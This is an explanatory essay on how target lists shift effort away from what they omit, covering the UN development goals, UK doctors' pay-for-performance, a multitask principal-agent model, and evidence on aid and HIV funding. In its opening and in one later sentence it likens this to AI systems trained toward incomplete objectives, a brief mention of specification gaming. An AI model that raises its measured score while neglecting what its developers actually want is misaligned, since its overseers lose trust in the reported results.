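# How target lists shift effort away from what they omit: the global development goals and AI training

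## What a target list is and how it can move effort

A target list is a set of stated objectives that one party uses to judge another's performance. Governments set such lists for hospitals and schools, firms set them for their staff, and since 2001 the United Nations has set them for international development. Any list leaves things out, and people judged by it may take effort away from what it omits to do more of what it includes. The same worry applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which developers train toward written or coded objectives that cover only part of what the developers want. The UN lists make a good test case because they have been in use for a quarter of a century and researchers have debated their side effects at length.

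### The two United Nations lists

The first list was the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), most of them due by 2015. Experts from the UN Secretariat, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on 8 goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators, listed in the UN Statistics Division's *Goals, targets and indicators* (2005). The goals covered poverty and hunger, primary education, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, infectious disease, the environment, and a "global partnership" on trade, debt and aid. A later revision raised the number of indicators to 60, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *MDG Indicators*. The UN's member states adopted the second list without a vote on 25 September 2015. The UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015) sets out 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) with 169 targets,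 most of them due by 2030, and presents them as building on the MDGs and completing what those did not achieve. After changes in March 2026, the SDGs have 234 distinct indicators, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators*.

Both lists have three levels. A goal is a broad aim, a target is a commitment under that goal, with a deadline and usually a number, and an indicator is the statistic that tracks the target. The first MDG, in UN DESA's *Official list of MDGs* (2015), was to eradicate extreme poverty and hunger. Its first target was to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the proportion of people living on less than a dollar a day. Three indicators tracked that target: the share of people below a poverty line, the "poverty gap ratio", and the poorest fifth's share of national consumption. The first two can diverge because the poverty gap ratio accounts for how far people are below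 the line, and the share of people below it does not.

"Usually numerical" fits the MDGs better than the SDGs. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) reports that only about 30 per cent of SDG targets state a quantity to reach, and that many cover several things that no single indicator can capture. It was written by the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators, the body of national statisticians that chose the SDG indicators. It also says that indicators "shape policy dialogue, guide attention, and translate broad goals into actions." If that is right, it matters a good deal which statistics are on the list.

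### Four effects of a list

Crowding out occurs when a list draws effort or money away from an outcome it omits. This is the most common criticism of the MDGs. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2014) drew together 11 case studies of particular goals and targets. It reported that the effects varied considerably, but that in all 11 cases the goal or target diverted attention from other important objectives.

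Narrowing happens when a listed goal comes to mean only what its indicator measures. The third MDG was to "promote gender equality and empower women". Its one target was to eliminate the gap between girls and boys in education, which a country could do without any change in women's pay, property rights or safety. Gender equality is on the list, so a reader who checks only for missing goals will overlook the problem.

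Gaming means raising the measured number without making the improvement it stands for. In *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses* (2013), an essay for the development policy centre ECDPM, Sakiko Fukuda-Parr gave the example of governments bulldozing slums to meet the target on slums. A better documented case is the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that began paying UK family doctors in April 2004 for meeting targets. At first it had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25 per cent of practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies of the scheme, cites evidence that the blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and were at the payment target.

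Gaming and crowding out need different remedies. An auditor can catch gaming by taking the blood pressure again. Crowding out can occur even when every reported number is accurate, because the listed outcome has improved and the loss is in something nobody is checking.

The fourth effect, spillover, is good for omitted outcomes. Some studies in the same review found "halo effects", in which doctors who were paid to do something for one group of patients also did more of it for patients who brought in no payment. They recorded more of these patients' risk factors and gave them more advice on quitting smoking. One plausible reason is that a practice that has set up a reminder system for some patients can use it for the rest at little extra cost.

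### Relative and absolute neglect

Much of the dispute over the MDGs is about what counts as neglect. Neglect of an omitted outcome is relative when it grows more slowly than the listed ones, and absolute when it shrinks. Neither kind is the same as crowding out, which means that the list caused the neglect by drawing effort away from the omitted outcome.

Suppose donors give 50 each to a listed and an omitted sector, and ten years later they give 130 to the listed sector and 70 to the omitted one. The omitted sector suffers relative neglect, because its share has fallen from 50 to 35 per cent, but not absolute neglect, because it receives 20 more than before. Whether the list harmed it depends on what donors would have done without the list, which the spending figures don't show. If they would have raised the total to 200 anyway and split it evenly, the list cost the omitted sector 30. If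 they would have kept giving 50 to each sector, the list brought the omitted sector an extra 20.

### The economic argument

The best-known statement of the problem is *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr. Kerr argued that organisations often hope for one kind of behaviour but reward another, and then get what they reward. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Kerr partly blamed a fascination with objective criteria, which leads managers to reward what they can count even when much of the job is hard to count. The article works through cases but has no formal model, so it gives little help in judging how serious the folly will be in a given situation.

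The model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A "principal" sets the terms, and an "agent" does work that has several parts. The agent decides how much effort to give each part. The burden on the agent depends on the whole combination of efforts, and the agent's pay rises with whatever the principal can measure. In older models with a single task, incentive pay motivates work and shares out risk. With several tasks, it also directs the agent's attention among them.

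Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to take time away from curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. A footnote in the paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who gamed a state test by passing pupils the answers. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even an honest teacher shifts effort toward the tested skills, because the teacher's hours are limited.

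The most important factor is how work on one task changes the difficulty of the other for the agent. Two tasks are substitutes if work on one makes the other harder, as when both draw on the same tired staff. They are complements if work on one makes the other easier, as when a nurse who has already travelled to a village to vaccinate children can weigh them too.

### A worked example

Take an agent who divides effort between a listed task, t1, and an omitted task, t2. The agent cares somewhat about both and values a unit of either at 1, as a health minister might want both fewer deaths from malaria and better mental health care. The list adds a bonus b for each unit of the listed task. The agent then chooses t1 and t2 to maximise

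(1 + b)t1 + t2 − ½(t1² + t2²) − g·t1·t2

The squared terms make each task harder the more of it the agent already does. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes the interaction: it is positive for substitutes, negative for complements and zero for unrelated tasks. Setting the marginal gain from each task to zero gives

t1 = (1 + b − g) / (1 − g²)

t2 = (1 − g(1 + b)) / (1 − g²)

A bonus of 0.5 then has these effects:

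| Tasks | g | Effort with no bonus (listed, omitted) | Effort with b = 0.5 (listed, omitted) | Change in omitted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 0 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 2, 2 | 2.67, 2.33 | +0.33 |

Only the substitutes show crowding out, but the omitted task falls behind the listed one in all three rows. The gap between listed and omitted outcomes can therefore widen without crowding out, even where the list helps what it omits. This is a serious problem for any argument that rests on relative neglect alone.

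The size of the bonus also matters. When g is 0.5, each extra unit of the listed task reduces the omitted task by half a unit, and a bonus of 1 reduces the omitted task to zero. As g approaches 1, the two tasks become interchangeable uses of the same hours, and even a tiny bonus reduces the omitted task to zero.

A list that crowds out other work is not necessarily a mistake. In the first row, the principal gains 0.67 units of the listed task and loses 0.33 of the other, which is a net gain in output unless the omitted task is worth more than twice as much as the listed one. The case for strong bonuses is weaker once the agent's effort is counted. Suppose each task is worth 1 to the principal and 1 to the agent, and the total adds both sides' benefits and subtracts the effort spent. Then the best bonus is 0.5, and a bonus of 1 leaves the two together no better off than no bonus.

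Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for the case where the principal cannot measure the second task at all. The best incentive on the first task is

α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)]

B1 and B2 are what a little more of each task is worth to the principal. The C terms describe how the agent's marginal costs change with effort, and C12 is the interaction between the tasks. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure of the first task. In the worked example, the numerator reduces to B1 − g·B2. With g at 0.5, it is zero when the omitted task is worth twice the listed one. If the omitted task is worth more than that, the principal does best to discourage the listed task, even though it is useful in itself. With complements, g is negative, so the second term adds to the first, and a valuable task that nobody can measure gives the principal a reason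 to reward the measurable one more.

How a target for one task affects effort on another depends on whether doing the first makes the second easier or harder for the agent. Vaccination and good nutrition may reinforce each other in keeping children alive, but a clinic paid only for vaccinations has no added reason to work on nutrition unless the vaccination visit makes that work easier. This weakens the argument that a short list is enough because everything in development is connected.

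### When weak incentives are best

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care over details is not. The job is worthless to the homeowner without some of that care. Apart from pay, the contractor cares only about the total time spent working, not how it is divided between schedule and details. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any such bonus would lead the contractor to give the schedule all their attention. The contractor will still do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, since people do not dislike all work, and has no reason to refuse when the homeowner asks for care over details.

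This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this version requires all activities to be equal substitutes and rules out complements. It also assumes an agent who will do something useful unpaid, which describes a conscientious teacher better than a government with no interest in its poorest citizens. It is safer to conclude more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for the agent's time.

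They also suggest that a principal give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the unmeasurable tasks to another, with weak incentives. This works only if the tasks can be separated, but a worker paid by the piece can always trade quality for speed within a single job.

For the UN goals, b has to stand for whatever makes listed outcomes count for more, such as aid, a good place in published comparisons, or reputation among donors, because nobody pays a government a bonus per child in school. Researchers have since applied the model to governments pursuing the school enrolment goal, and others have built a similar model for AI systems with an incomplete objective.

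### What evidence would show crowding out

Crowding out is a causal claim, so the evidence for it has to compare what happened to the omitted outcome with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the list. The British doctors' scheme shows two ways of making that estimate, and how much the result can depend on which one is used.

One way to check whether a target list has moved effort is to extend the earlier trend. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) compared 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not with the paths projected from the years before payment began. Quality improved substantially on all of them between 2001 and 2007, so a plain before-and-after comparison would have shown no harm. But Doran and colleagues concluded that the gains on rewarded care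 led to small losses elsewhere. Ho and colleagues report that the median for the 19 unrewarded activities was exactly on trend after one year and 1.9 percentage points below it after three. Nearly all of the shortfall was in simple routines such as taking measurements, where the median was 4.3 points below trend, compared with 0.2 for treatments.

This looks like modest crowding out without absolute neglect, but a slowdown that was coming anyway would look the same. Care had been improving before 2004 because of new clinical guidelines and training, and such improvement slows as it nears its ceiling. For some rewarded activities, extending the earlier trend by three years gives a figure above 100 per cent, which is impossible. Ho and colleagues nonetheless read the figures as some evidence of crowding out, and think it likely occurred more widely, since the health service was short of resources.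 They cite qualitative studies in which many practice staff thought the focus on the scheme's indicators had drawn attention away from unrewarded care and from patients' own concerns.

A comparison group gives a firmer estimate because it excludes the influence of anything that affected both groups alike. Scotland abandoned the scheme in 2016 and England kept it, so *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) uses English practices to estimate what would have happened in Scottish ones had the payments continued.

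The MDGs don't allow such a clean comparison, because the UN set one list for the whole developing world at the same time. Researchers have to compare outcomes with earlier trends, or compare countries and sectors where the list had more influence with those where it had less. They also need data on the omitted outcomes from before and after 2001, preferably from someone with no stake in the targets, but nobody was collecting data on many of those outcomes.

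## 1990–2001: how the Millennium Development Goals were chosen and what was left out

At UN conferences in the 1990s, governments had already promised to pursue most of what the MDGs omitted. The programmes they agreed to were far longer than the eight goals of 2001. In *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, the development scholar David Hulme (2009) used interviews, meeting records and successive drafts to trace how those programmes became a short list. Much of the bargaining took place in private, so his account is more reliable on what changed between drafts than on why.

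### From conferences to a list

UN development targets had a poor record before 1990. Ministers would announce an ambitious goal, do little about it, and then agree at a later conference to the same goal with a later deadline. The World Summit for Children in 1990 had more follow-up. It set goals for child and maternal deaths, schooling, literacy, malnutrition, water and sanitation. Jim Grant, the head of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, then travelled the world asking national leaders about their progress. About 155 countries submitted plans, and over 100 ran monitoring surveys.

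Delegates at a 1994 conference in Cairo agreed on universal access to reproductive health care, which includes family planning and safe childbirth. In 1995 a summit in Copenhagen made eradicating poverty a priority and also covered employment, and a conference in Beijing adopted a broad platform on women's rights and power. By 1996 many participants were complaining of "summit fatigue".

Rich countries drew up the first list, partly because their aid budgets were falling after the Cold War. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, wanted something that voters and politicians would support. In 1995 it set up a working group, which asked junior staff to list what the UN conferences had agreed. Britain and Japan wanted a single goal on income poverty. The American delegates replied that "poverty" was an unpopular idea in the United States, and preferred concrete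 aims such as getting children into school. A longer list would also please more campaign groups, since most would find their cause on it.

The International Development Goals of May 1996 included halving extreme poverty, universal primary education, fewer child and maternal deaths, and reproductive health services for all by 2015. The all-male working group that drafted them reduced the agenda of the Beijing women's conference to equal schooling for girls and boys, largely because of Japanese objections. It also left out the "20/20" proposal, under which developing countries would spend 20 per cent of their budgets on basic social services and donors would give those services 20 per cent of their aid. Hulme could not establish why the proposal was omitted, though British officials disliked setting an arbitrary spending share for every country.

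The UN meanwhile prepared its own list for a summit in September 2000. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's draft, published that April, contained no goals for reproductive health, maternal deaths or child deaths. The summit's Millennium Declaration, which 189 countries approved, restored the goals for maternal and child deaths but not the one for reproductive health. Its drafters put the goals they expected to act on in paragraph 19. Paragraph 20 held aims that had met resistance or lost priority, including gender equality and decent work for young people.

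That left two competing lists. At a meeting in Washington in March 2001, Mark Malloch Brown, the head of the UN Development Programme, told the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund that the UN would accept their oversight of poor countries' poverty plans if they backed targets drawn from the Declaration. Colin Bradford, who had helped to start the 1996 list, feared that hostile legislators would see two lists as a sign of confusion. He photocopied a handwritten table matching the two sets of goals and passed it round. A group of officials from the UN, the Bank, the Fund and the OECD then merged them. The United Nations published the result on 6 September 2001 as an annex to Annan's "Road Map" for carrying out the Declaration.

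### The selection criteria

The annex called for a short list that would change little over the years and that the general public could easily understand. The list also had to suit donors. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues report that Michael Doyle, the adviser to Kofi Annan who oversaw it, wanted a package that would be treated as their own by governments that were attached to the 1996 goals.

*The Making of the Millennium Development Goals* (Hulme, 2007) traces some of these criteria to results-based management, which many rich countries had adopted for their public services. Its followers wanted "SMART" targets: stretching, measurable, agreed, realistic and time-limited. The donors replaced the Copenhagen summit's aim of eradicating extreme poverty with halving it by 2015, which they thought achievable. Human rights and political participation were hard to measure, so drafters put them in introductions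 and conclusions and kept them off the lists.

Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official who chaired the 2001 group with Doyle, gives a simpler rule in *The MDG Story* (2011). He writes that, with some exceptions, the group took from the Declaration only the targets that had agreed indicators and robust data. This rule excluded the quality of education, the affordability of water, good governance, and civil and political rights.

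Weak data could keep a topic off the list, but not if the topic had strong enough backers. One target was a "significant improvement" in the lives of 100 million slum dwellers, although "slum dweller" had no accepted definition. Vandemoortele attributes the target's inclusion to the influence of international agencies. Several members of the group also doubted that anyone could measure dollar-a-day poverty reliably, but donor governments had worked hard to get that measure into the Declaration.

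The group also chose 1990 as the starting date, partly because the conferences had used that year and partly because the targets looked unrealistic if counted from 2000. Vandemoortele recalls that the group had no authority to change "an iota" of the Declaration, but the text was vague about when most reductions should begin. For child and maternal deaths, however, it did imply a baseline, since it called for reductions from "current rates". Counting from 1990 therefore changed what governments had promised on these targets. Cutting a death rate by two-thirds requires a fall of about 7.1 per cent a year over 15 years, but about 4.3 per cent a year over 25.

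### What was missing

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues compared the goals with the conference agendas that they partly replaced. The main omissions were these:

| Subject | What governments had agreed or discussed in the 1990s | What remained in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | School quality, early childhood, adult literacy and secondary schooling, under the "Education for All" agenda | Completion of primary school, and equal access for girls and boys at all levels |
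| Women | The broad Beijing platform | A target on schooling, with indicators on literacy, paid work and seats in parliament |
| Reproductive health | Universal access to services | A target on maternal deaths, with contraceptive use as an indicator under HIV/AIDS |
| Employment | Jobs as a main theme of the Copenhagen summit | A target on work for young people, under Goal 8 |
| Inequality | Less exclusion and a fairer spread of growth | The poorest fifth's share of consumption, as an indicator with no target |
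| Productive capacity | Support for small farms and urban economies, among other things | No target for farming or industry |

Poor data explain only part of this table. Statisticians could count secondary school pupils as readily as primary ones. Hulme partly blames poor strategy by the International Labour Organization and trade unions in the 1990s for employment's weak position in the goals. He believes OECD governments would have rejected any goal to reduce inequality. The decision to list ends rather than means worked against including productive capacity. Farms and factories are means of raising incomes, so on that principle a poverty target already covers them.

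According to the annex, the list "does not undercut in any way" the goals agreed at the conferences, so those left off it still formally stood. But campaigners believed that a place on the list mattered a great deal. Hulme quotes the family planning advocate Steven Sinding as saying, "If you're not an MDG, you're not on the agenda".

Vandemoortele thinks this attitude was the mistake. A list that covered everything would be too long for politicians, journalists and teachers to use, and campaigners could have used the short one more imaginatively. They could, for example, have used a schooling target to argue for roads and bridges. This answer works well for anything that helps to meet a target, but it offers little to people working on issues such as the care of the elderly.

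### The politics of reproductive health

Of the omissions, reproductive health is the hardest to explain by technical criteria. The 1996 goals had included it, and data existed, since the 2001 group used the contraceptive prevalence rate as an indicator for the HIV/AIDS goal. Bradford called this use of the indicator a "fuzzy compromise", meant to partly compensate supporters of reproductive health.

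Hulme's explanation centres on how Annan's draft was prepared in early 2000. The Vatican, conservative Christian groups in North America and a few conservative Muslim governments saw reproductive rights as a route to abortion rights. The Vatican is only an observer at the UN and has no vote, but Sudan, Libya and Iran belonged to the G77, a bloc of about 130 developing countries that takes positions by consensus. The bloc was divided and settled on a position that its most conservative members could accept. Annan needed a unanimous summit and would not risk a text that most UN members might reject. The same opponents blocked the goal on maternal deaths at this stage, because they suspected it was a covert way to promote reproductive rights.

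Hulme is not neutral about these events. A separate paper, *Reproductive Health and the Millennium Development Goals* (Hulme, 2009), argued that such tactics had damaged the moral standing of religious institutions. But Stan Bernstein of the UN Population Fund gave a similar reason for the omission. According to a news report summarised by KFF, an American health policy organisation, he said that the planners had thought reproductive health and women's rights too controversial. The International Organizations Research Group, in a white paper sympathetic to the Vatican, called access to reproductive health a "phantom goal" promoted by special interests.

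Two other accounts differ on when the omission occurred. The Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, blames the administration of George W. Bush and its allies in the G77. Bush took office in January 2001, after governments had approved the Declaration, so his administration can explain only the last stage. Vandemoortele rejects Hulme's statement that the goal disappeared in the 2001 negotiations, because the Declaration never mentioned reproductive health. His correction is fair and fits Hulme's own evidence that the decisive defeat came in 2000. The 2001 group still bears some responsibility, since its task was to reconcile the Declaration with a 1996 list that did include the goal, but it could have restored the goal only by defying the governments that had kept it out.

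### Goal 8 and the duties of rich countries

The 1996 list set no targets for rich countries. Developing countries would not accept another list that applied only to them, so the 2001 group added Goal 8, on trade, debt, aid, medicines and technology. It had seven targets and 17 indicators but no deadlines. The UN's long-standing aid target, 0.7 per cent of donors' national income, appeared only in brackets inside an indicator. Another indicator tracked the share of aid going to basic social services but left out the 20/20 proposal's target of 20 per cent.

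The OECD already published detailed aid statistics, so progress towards an aid target could also have been measured. Hulme says there was no such target because the United States and Japan would not accept a dated commitment to 0.7 per cent. Rich countries agreed on the direction of their policies but not on how far or how fast to go. The list therefore held poor countries to numbers and dates but included no firm test of whether rich countries had kept their side of the bargain.

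### From reporting tool to planning tool

The officials who merged the two lists said their purpose was to "harmonize reporting", meaning that international agencies would track the same statistics. By 2005 the UN was using the list more ambitiously, as a set of targets for national planning. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues point to two documents from that year. Annan's report *In Larger Freedom* called on countries that already had poverty strategies to revise them to meet the 2015 deadline. *Investing in Development*, from a UN project under the economist Jeffrey Sachs, recommended national strategies aimed at the list's numerical targets.

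This change makes crowding out more likely. A list that only standardises statistics gives a health ministry little reason to reassign its staff. Once the list also shapes the ministry's plans and aid requests, neglecting a listed outcome harms the ministry in a way that neglecting an omitted one does not.

Vandemoortele argues that the harm came from applying the global targets to each country, not from their design. The targets extrapolated worldwide trends and were never meant for every country to meet. The world can halve its poverty rate while some countries cut theirs by more than half and others by less. If every country had to at least halve its own rate, the world would overshoot the target. Applying one target everywhere is also unfair to countries that start far behind. A country that raises primary enrolment from 30 to 70 per cent has achieved more than one that goes from 97 to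 100, but only the second meets the target. Vandemoortele also objects that donors and economists made dollar-a-day poverty the central target and used it to promote growth, when the list was meant to widen the idea of development beyond income.

Vandemoortele already held this view when Sachs's project gave all developing countries the same targets. Hulme records that he and other UN development staff thought the decision "crazy". Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein (2010), in *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured*, agree that the goals were not planning targets. But they also cite Hamid Tabatabai, an official in a programme against child labour, who replied that the UN's own documents constantly contradicted Vandemoortele's reading. UN reports discussed whether countries and regions were "on track". The World Bank counted the countries that were "off track" or "seriously off track", and the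 Asian Development Bank sorted its members similarly.

The founding texts also weaken the defence that the list was misused. The 2001 annex promised progress reports on individual countries as well as the world, and gave "national and international priority-setting" as a reason for keeping the list short. The 1996 version of the child mortality goal had called for a two-thirds reduction "in each developing country". Vandemoortele has a good case against using one set of numbers to grade every country, but the people who drew up the list meant it to influence governments' priorities, and they had decided what to leave out before anyone misused it.

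## 1995–2010: where aid money went

Aid budgets are a good way to check whether the MDGs changed priorities as their drafters intended. Donors report their aid to the OECD by sector, and the records start before 2001, so researchers can compare aid for listed and omitted causes before and after the list. Explaining the changes is harder, because the list was only one of several influences on donors at the time.

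### Shares and amounts

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues averaged donor governments' direct aid over three periods. The amounts below are in billions of 2011 dollars per year, and the percentages are shares of the aid that donors assigned to a particular sector.

| Sector | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All social sectors | 15.8 (43%) | 30.7 (57%) | 46.2 (55%) |
| Education | 3.6 (10%) | 7.4 (14%) | 9.6 (12%) |
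| Health | 2.3 (6%) | 4.1 (8%) | 5.3 (6%) |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.4 (1%) | 2.1 (4%) | 5.7 (7%) |
| Water and sanitation | 3.6 (10%) | 3.8 (7%) | 5.9 (7%) |
| Economic infrastructure | 11.8 (32%) | 11.5 (21%) | 18.2 (22%) |
| Agriculture | 2.8 (7%) | 2.8 (5%) | 4.6 (5%) |

Economic infrastructure, such as roads and power supply, had no target. Its share of aid fell by a third after 2000, but because total aid was growing, the amount fell by only 3 per cent and later rose to 54 per cent above its starting point. The social sectors received 88 per cent of the growth in total aid between the first two periods.

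The amount of aid that infrastructure lost depends on what donors would have given without the goals. If they would have raised total aid by the same amount and kept giving infrastructure the same share, it would have received about $17.2 billion a year in 2001–2006, $5.7 billion more than it did. If aid grew only because of the goals, infrastructure lost at most $0.3 billion a year. The figures exclude lending by the World Bank and the regional development banks, and they show what donors committed, which can differ from what donors spent.

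Having a target did not guarantee funding. Water had a target, but its share of aid fell from 10 to 7 per cent. Hunger also had one, but annual aid for growing food crops fell from $161 million to $101 million before rising to $245 million. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues attribute the renewed interest in food to the 2008 price crisis, not to the goals. They call the targets on hunger and employment "poor cousins" of the income poverty target, which got most of the attention.

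Punam Chuhan-Pole, an economist at the World Bank, objected in its *Comments on Synthesis Paper* (2014) that Fukuda-Parr and colleagues had no rigorous evidence of harm from the goals, and that several other studies had found the MDGs had little effect on policy. The objection is fair for the aid figures, because three averages with no comparison group can show that priorities changed but not that the goals caused the change.

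### Family planning

Family planning is the strongest evidence that the list did damage. After conservative governments kept reproductive health out of the Millennium Declaration, both the reported amount of aid for family planning and its share fell. The figures come from a survey of donors that the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) ran with a Dutch research institute. They are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and the last year is provisional.

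| Spending on | 1995 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family planning | 723 | 723 | 518 | 725 | 405 | 500 | 404 |
| Other reproductive health | 237 | 370 | 516 | 782 | 1,091 | 1,136 | 1,394 |
| Both together | 960 | 1,093 | 1,034 | 1,507 | 1,496 | 1,636 | 1,798 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 118 | 336 | 575 | 1,339 | 1,862 | 4,885 | 6,335 |

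Between 1995 and 2010, family planning fell from 55 per cent of "population" aid, which covers these categories and research, to 5 per cent. The timing does not fit the MDGs well. Family planning spending dropped by $205 million between 1998 and 2000, before the goals existed, and was back at its old level in 2002, the first full year after the UN published them. Most of the later fall came in 2003, when family planning spending dropped by $320 million. Spending on other reproductive health rose by $309 million that year, so their total hardly changed. Donors may have moved money from contraception to other care, or they may have started to report the same programmes under a different heading.

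Suzanne Petroni (2009), in *The Decline in Funding for Family Planning*, thought the reporting was at fault. She worked for a foundation that funded such programmes and had answered the survey for both it and the US government. The Cairo conference had urged donors to fund reproductive health as a whole, and many that did so had no separate figure for family planning. Britain, Sweden and Norway each reported spending nothing on it in 2005, although all three paid for it within broader programmes. The institute had to estimate a breakdown for donors that gave none, and some large foundations sent no data.

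The UN shared some of these doubts. Its *Flow of financial resources for assisting in the implementation of the Programme* (2010), which UNFPA prepared, acknowledges that donors found it increasingly hard to separate the categories. The HIV category originally covered only prevention, but from the 1999 survey onwards it also included treatment and care, partly because donors could no longer report prevention separately. Some of the recorded growth in HIV spending around that year therefore comes from the change in definition.

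Petroni disputed a claim by John Bongaarts and Steven Sinding that funding for family planning had fallen by 30 per cent since the mid-1990s. In their reply, they agreed that many donors counted family planning under reproductive health. They calculated that, assuming half of all reproductive health money went to family planning, its funding still fell from $842 million in 1995 to $718 million in 2007 at constant prices. They added that programme managers had already seen contraceptives become less available.

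Their estimate is fragile. It relies on a UN report from early 2009, and UNFPA's later figures for 2007 are $462 million for family planning and $1,467 million for other reproductive health. The first sum plus half the second is $1,196 million. US consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent between 1995 and 2007, which makes this about $880 million at 1995 prices, slightly more than the 1995 figure. Nobody knows what share of reproductive health money went to family planning. Assuming the share was the same in both years, funding fell in real terms on these numbers only if it was less than about 46 per cent.

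Bongaarts and Sinding have a reason to think it was low, since other kinds of reproductive health care, such as emergency care in childbirth, were expanding rapidly. That care serves the MDG target on maternal deaths. If donors paid for it by cutting funding for contraception, that would be the crowding out the critics describe, and the combined total would not show it. The number of women of childbearing age was also growing, so funding per woman grew less, or fell more, than any of these totals. Contraception's share of funding indisputably fell, but the evidence for an absolute fall is too weak to support the argument that the MDGs reduced women's access to contraception.

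### HIV money and other health aid

HIV funding was large enough to worry people in other parts of health care. *'Show me the money'*, an analysis of US health aid from 1995 to 2019, gives examples. In Uganda and Ethiopia, HIV funding in 2003 and 2004 exceeded each government's annual health budget, though only 1.4 per cent of Ethiopians had the virus. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria, its leading cause of illness and death, and a government report there criticised "a gross misallocation of resources".

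These examples show that donors favoured HIV, but not that other causes would otherwise have received the money. In a series of papers, including one in 2008, the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman compared donors' commitments to HIV, other infectious diseases, population programmes and health systems. He concluded that HIV funding may have held back aid for population programmes and health systems, but may also have helped some other causes. His comparisons were descriptive, so they could not separate the effect of HIV money from the effects of other changes.

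In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011) tried to isolate the effect of HIV aid on other health aid. Their working paper covers 44 countries from 1991 to 2007 and uses the amounts donors paid out, not shares. It relates each country's aid for malaria, tuberculosis, the general health system and everything else to its HIV aid in the same year and the year before. The model also allows for national income, lasting differences between countries, and changes that affected all countries in a given year.

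Lordan and colleagues found that a 1 per cent rise in a country's HIV aid was associated with a 0.09 per cent fall in aid for its health system. At that rate, a doubling of HIV aid would be associated with a fall of about 6 per cent. They found no effect on aid for tuberculosis, which they attribute to donors treating the two diseases as complements, because HIV makes active tuberculosis much more likely. None of the effects appeared in countries where at most 1 per cent of adults had HIV.

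Their largest estimate, that a 1 per cent rise in HIV aid cut malaria aid by 11 per cent the following year, is implausible. It implies that a country whose HIV aid rose by a tenth would lose almost two-thirds of its malaria aid. *Evolution and patterns of global health financing 1995–2014*, a study of health spending in 184 countries, lists malaria with HIV and tuberculosis as the areas where aid grew fastest between 2000 and 2009. HIV and malaria aid could still have competed within particular countries. But malaria was also on the MDG list, so even a sound estimate would only be evidence of one listed disease displacing another. The result for health systems is more relevant to the causes the list omitted, and that effect is small.

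Better data might not settle the matter, because the sources give different figures for basic quantities. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non- HIV priority services in Zambia* cites two estimates of HIV's share of health aid in 2007, 23 per cent and 47 per cent.

### HIV money and health services

HIV programmes can also displace other health care by hiring its nurses, even when they take none of its money. Grépin (2012) studied how HIV aid affected other health services in sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010. HIV aid reduced childhood immunisation in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers per head, but may have improved some maternal services, such as blood tests in pregnancy. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, vaccination and HIV treatment are substitutes where nurses are scarce, while HIV tests and other blood tests in pregnancy are complements.

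Much of the later research concerns the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which started work in 2004. Luboga, Stover and colleagues (2016), in *Did PEPFAR investments result in health system strengthening?*, collected records for 2005 to 2011 from all 112 of Uganda's district health offices. They measured PEPFAR's investment by the number of patients on HIV drugs. Compared with the districts with the least investment, those with the most had 11 per cent fewer outpatient visits by children under five, 22 per cent fewer tuberculosis tests and 5 per cent fewer births in health facilities, after adjusting for HIV prevalence, sanitation and schooling. Luboga and colleagues regard the declines as small and conclude only that PEPFAR did not strengthen the wider health system.

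By contrast, a much larger comparison found no sign of crowding out on any of seven measures. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) used data from 1990 to 2018 to compare 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 that received little or none. After 2004, immunisation rose faster in the recipient countries, and deaths of mothers and children fell faster. Gaumer and colleagues suggest that PEPFAR helped by training health workers and opening clinics in places that had none, and cite research in which clinicians hired for HIV work spent 30 to 40 per cent of their time on general care. *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* (Kates, Crown and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 2022 and estimated that PEPFAR reduced child deaths by 30 per 1,000 births, or 38 per cent of the 2004 level.

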